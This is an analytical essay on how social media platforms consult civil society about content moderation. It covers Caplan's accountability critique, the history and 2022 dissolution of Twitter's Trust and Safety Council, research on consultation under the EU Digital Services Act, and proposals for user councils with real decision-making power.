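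A dispute in late 2026 fits the darker view better. On 27 October the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public posts about matters such as migrant smuggling and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order a platform to remove a post. According to Jahangir, a coalition of 28 rights organisations objected that platforms would treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders". The Commission's own guidelines, still in draft in mid-November, recommend keeping flagger status separate from the power to issue such orders. Frontex would only request them, so the proposal might technically follow that advice. But a platform would have a reason to comply with Frontex that it doesn't have with a charity whose staff flag posts in their spare time, even though both would have the same legal status.

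## Legitimacy and accountability: Caplan's argument and the evidence to 2026

Caplan mainly worries that these arrangements may leave companies less answerable to the public than before. Companies that have lost public trust gain credibility from their partners, who get, in Del Harvey's words, a "voice, but not a vote". Caplan points out that the companies need not give those partners "any real power over decisions" in return.

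Secrecy makes this worse, because members of trust and safety councils often sign non-disclosure agreements and meet in private. The public can't see what they recommended or whether the company listened. The members often can't tell either, because they have no way to compare their influence with that of another charity, a regulator or the company's own lawyers. Caplan's most distinctive claim is that criticism these groups once voiced in public "is now absorbed into the operations of these companies". For example, a charity that thinks a harassment rule is failing now tells its contact at the company instead of a newspaper.

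Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Accountability ordinarily requires that people can identify who made a decision and impose some consequence. When a company, a council and several experts have all contributed to a rule, each can blame the others. Caplan draws on the "problem of many hands", a phrase that Dennis Thompson coined in 1980 for government and that Helberger and colleagues applied to platforms. She concludes that a highly controlled network "may lead to less accountability overall".

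This last step fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. Some of the research Caplan cites concerns networks in which, as Gerry Stoker put it, "no one is in charge", but someone is clearly in charge of a brokered network. If Twitter's council had no vote, then Twitter made the decision, and anyone who disliked it knew whom to blame. The public couldn't see who had persuaded Twitter or whose advice it had rejected. That matters because a company can more easily avoid answering for a decision when nobody outside knows the reasons for it, but it matters less than not knowing who decided.

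Caplan grants that these networks can also do some good. They can bring more expertise and a wider range of people into decisions, which matters in an industry with a poor record on diversity. They can add some negotiation to decisions that a company used to make from the top down, and help its policy staff respond to problems in particular communities. She draws most of these benefits, and most of the dangers, from general research on governance networks. In 2022 she wrote that the networks' effect on platforms' content policies was still unclear.

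### Twitter's council

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council is the best-documented case. Twitter formed it in 2016 for advice on problems such as hate speech, child exploitation and self-harm, and by 2022 it had around 100 member organisations (O'Brien and Ortutay, *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council*, 2022). Members included the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (Axios, *Twitter disbands Trust and Safety Council*, 2022). Patricia Cartes, the employee who set up the council, said the company wanted experts from around the world who could warn it how a new policy or product might affect their communities.

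Members later said that the council had worked well for about two years. In August 2019, some of them wrote to Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, that it had "eroded to practically nothing". They had gone months without updates, and in some regions they couldn't reach their contacts at the company. Twitter also didn't warn them about policy or product changes, according to Engadget's *Twitter's Trust and Safety advisors say the company isn't listening* (2019). For example, without asking the council, Twitter narrowed a much-publicised rule against dehumanising speech to cover only religious groups. The council had had one scheduled call with Twitter that year, and no senior employees took part, according to a WIRED report quoted in One Man and His Blog's *Twitter seems to have accidentally unfollowed its trust & safety advisors* (2019).

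Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. He announced a new "content moderation council" to help with major decisions, then changed his mind. Meanwhile, Twitter kept rescheduling meetings with its existing council. On 8 December, three members resigned, publicly saying that users' safety was declining. Musk amplified posts accusing them and Twitter's former leaders of doing too little about child sexual exploitation, and the three became targets of online abuse. On 12 December, some of the remaining members emailed Twitter to demand that it stop misrepresenting their role. That evening, less than an hour before the council's first scheduled meeting under Musk, Twitter dissolved it by email. Caplan took the episode as a sign of how much these networks depend on the company's goodwill. Meta's later decision to close its US fact-checking programme was another sign of this dependence.

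The attacks on the members illustrate Caplan's point about responsibility better than the examples she gives. In a *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), sixteen former members wrote that they had never decided what happened to specific posts or accounts and had no say in how Twitter handled illegal content. In her white paper, Caplan mentions Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human operator. Something similar happened to Twitter's advisers. They had lent the company their good names, and its new owner and others blamed them for decisions they had no power to make.

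Cartes said the council's closure meant "no more checks and balances". That seems to overstate the council's power. It couldn't stop Twitter from ignoring it in 2019, and the new management never consulted the full membership. Members could warn the company and, if it ignored them, resign. Twitch reportedly ended its own Safety Advisory Council in 2024.

### Whether criticism disappears

The 2019 letter and a 2020 advertising boycott of Facebook both seem to count against the claim that these networks absorb criticism. Civil rights groups organised the boycott, called #StopHateForProfit, and some of the boycott's leaders had been working with the company for years. When Facebook executives promised to do more about hate speech, the organisers dismissed the promises as "spin". Derrick Johnson, chief executive of the NAACP, said a meeting with the company had been the "same conversation from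 the past two years".

The letter is weaker counter-evidence than it looks. Its signatories put up with months of silence before writing privately to Twitter's leadership, and the letter became public only because WIRED obtained a copy. The boycott is stronger counter-evidence, since its leaders tried private talks and then attacked the company in public and targeted its income. It suggests that consultation sometimes delays criticism without ending it. A group can also work with one company while campaigning against another, as the NAACP did when it joined Pinterest's Inclusion Advisory Council that December.

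Caplan describes public complaints like these as rare. They may well be, but that could mean either that members are satisfied or that they keep their criticism private. A better test would follow the same groups before and after they joined a council, or compare similar companies with and without one, and measure how often each company explained or reversed its decisions. Neither Caplan nor the later studies discussed below make such a comparison.

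Without that comparison, it is unclear what baseline "less accountability" refers to. Platforms also wrote their rules largely out of public view before they had councils. Nobody could attribute a difference at Twitter after 2022 to the missing council alone, because the company's owner and much of its enforcement changed at about the same time.

### Whose advice gets through

There is better evidence on which outsiders had influence. Drawing on more than 60 interviews with advocates and company representatives, the legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin found in a 2022 study that groups that wanted stricter rules on speech had been more effective in the preceding few years than groups that feared for freedom of expression. She attributed this to their greater skill at using legal arguments and settling on a lobbying agenda, and doubted that a change in public opinion explained it. Companies could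 therefore consult groups with opposing views and still end up with rules that mostly reflected one side.

Caplan uses this finding to show that consultation isn't neutral, but she adds in a footnote that the study is "not exhaustive" and that the question may need more research. The finding may also be out of date, because Meta's retreat from fact-checking in the United States suggests that the advocates who did well before 2022 have since lost influence, at least at that company.

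Dvoskin has also changed her view of participation. In 2022 she proposed ways to adjust and strengthen it, but *The Illusion of Inclusion* (2025) called the whole model "unsound in both theory and practice". She argues that companies cooperate only on some issues and advocates press only for what they value, so an interest that appeals to neither side never enters the negotiation. Scholars and activists often respond by asking for more diverse, expert or independent advocates, but Dvoskin thinks this would not solve the problem. She wants the state to have a central role in keeping public debate plural, with laws that push companies towards public values.

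Dvoskin's objection goes further than Caplan's. Caplan objects that the outsiders have no power and that nobody can see what they do, and a company could fix both problems by giving its council a vote and opening its meetings. Dvoskin's objection would apply even then, because the council's members would still not represent the public.

### Consultation under the Digital Services Act

European law now gives the largest platforms a reason to consult civil society. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or children. One of the law's recitals, which are explanatory and non-binding, says platforms should consult civil society when they do this.

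In *Who speaks and who is heard?* (February 2026), Correia de Carvalho and Griffin examined how this was working. They held a one-day workshop in Paris in April 2025 with 14 people, including digital rights campaigners, researchers, an investigative journalist and a labour organiser for content moderators, and supplemented it with 21 interviews. The workshop participants all did work relevant to online hate, abuse and harassment, but they disagreed about how much platforms should remove.

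The participants described six main ways of influencing how platforms handle risks: research, lobbying platforms, lobbying regulators and policymakers, lawsuits, formal complaints, and publicity. They considered lobbying the platforms one of the least useful. Those who had followed the first round of risk reports saw little real consultation and thought much of it was "box-checking". Companies often sent junior or communications staff to meetings. Some trust and safety employees were sympathetic but too junior to change much. People who shared research with a company often never learned what the company had done with it. The one use of meetings was to get information out of the companies.

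Some participants thought access had worsened since the law took effect. They suspected that companies were afraid of revealing possible violations, and they also blamed the political climate in the United States. If the first explanation is right, the law has discouraged some of the informal conversations Caplan wrote about, even though it was meant to encourage consultation.

Many participants preferred methods that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Lawsuits seemed especially promising, although legal experts generally agree that courts can't enforce Articles 34 and 35 directly, so campaigners have to rely on more precise parts of the law. In October 2025, for example, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom won an order requiring Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands make a chronological feed their default. One digital rights organisation said that complaints to regulators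 had probably been its most successful tactic, though the resulting changes were small. Another participant found that companies responded more when advocates were confrontational and had media support.

These accounts support Caplan's view that consultation gives outsiders little power. They fit less well with the idea that it silences them, since at least one organisation had moved resources from lobbying companies to more confrontational work. But groups can still have reasons to stay quiet. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin found that many felt pressure to choose between cooperating as insiders and criticising as outsiders, and that well-connected groups worried about losing their independence. Going to court doesn't always free groups to speak, because a lawsuit can also require confidentiality.

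The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are, and two of the organisations specialise in lawsuits, which may explain some of the enthusiasm for litigation. The study also records only the advocates' side. A company might say that it took their advice into account but didn't tell them.

Regulators were more useful to these groups than platforms were, but mainly to organisations with money, contacts in Brussels and concerns that matched the European Commission's priorities. Those organisations got a hearing more easily than the content moderators' union or grassroots groups did. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin recommend that regulators give underrepresented groups material support and consider how inclusively a platform consults when judging whether it has complied with the law. Platforms would then have less control over who is heard, but they would still decide how to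 respond.

### Refusing a role or demanding a larger one

Siapera and Farries (2025), in *Platform governance and civil society organisations*, doubt that better consultation would solve the problem. They draw on Michel Foucault's account of neoliberal government, in which the state hands some of its tasks to markets and private bodies. They argue that civil society groups can end up legitimizing the system they oppose. A group that asks a platform for a fairer appeals process in effect accepts that the platform should run the process, even if its members would rather break the company up.

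They interviewed senior staff at five leading digital rights groups in Europe in March and April 2024, studied the groups' websites, and drew on one author's experience as a director of such a group. The interviewees ranged from reformers, who wanted platforms to become more open and inclusive, to people who wanted to dismantle the platforms' business model. None of the groups took money directly from platforms, and only one was undecided about doing so in future.

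Companies had other ways to influence civil society groups, such as inviting them to events and supplying research. One interviewee said that YouTube had used a civil society letter to make it seem that the two sides agreed. Another thought that groups had pushed for the DSA's transparency and auditing rules partly because the rules would give them work.

YouTube tried to borrow credibility from advocates, just as Caplan describes, and they told it never to do so again. Five interviews can't establish how often companies succeed at this. The broader theory is difficult to test because it treats even hostile demands as a possible source of support for the system. Siapera and Farries do leave room for groups to resist, and they advise groups to set their own terms for dealing with platforms and to announce those terms loudly.

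In *Platform Democracy Now!*, Gowder (2023) argues that the public should have a much larger role in platforms' decisions, with real power. He begins with a failed experiment at Facebook, which started letting users vote on its rules in 2009. A result bound the company only if 30% of users took part, and fewer than 1% did that year. In 2012, Facebook held a vote on whether to abolish the votes. A large majority of voters wanted to keep them, but turnout again fell short, and Facebook abolished them.

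Gowder blames the unrealistic threshold, but he also thinks that hundreds of millions of people with conflicting interests can't sensibly settle a complex policy with one yes-or-no vote. His alternative is a system of councils in three layers, covering the whole social media industry:

- *Local councils* would have up to about 50 paid members, whom a lottery would select from users and non-users. They would hear appeals and propose changes to the rules for their own communities, and companies would have to publish a reasoned reply.
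- *Regional councils*, with a majority of members from the local ones, would see major rule changes in advance. If about 80% of these councils objected to a change, they could block it.
- A *global council* would get privileged access to company information, report publicly on harms and propose changes to how the platforms work.

This design would deal with several of Caplan's complaints. The companies would not choose the members, and they would publish replies showing what a council had asked for and why they had refused. Gowder also expects people to share more of what they know when they can affect the outcome. He points out that Facebook's contractors employed many moderators in the Philippines, yet political trolling there surprised the company because the moderators had no way to pass on what they knew and little incentive to try.

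The companies would keep the dominant role in writing the rules, however, so the more radical of Siapera and Farries's interviewees might see the councils as one more way to make the business model respectable. The 80% threshold might also mean that councils rarely use their veto. Gowder would let members serve anonymously to protect them from outside pressure. The abuse of Twitter's advisers shows why they might need that protection, but the public will find it hard to hold members to account without knowing who they are.

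Companies also have no clear reason to agree to any of this when they can have advisory councils that they are free to ignore or close. Gowder argues that sharing power would serve companies' own interests, and would ideally have an international treaty provide the legal framework. Monteiro (2026) proposes "platform federalism", in which user communities would have primary authority over content rules, the platform would keep only a list of specified powers, and the two sides would settle the boundary through collective bargaining. To give companies a more direct incentive, Monteiro suggests that the law could protect a platform from liability for its users' posts only if it creates this structure. Reddit's communities would get the kind of guarantee missing from what the company calls its "federal system". Users who belong to no organised community would still need someone to bargain for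 them.
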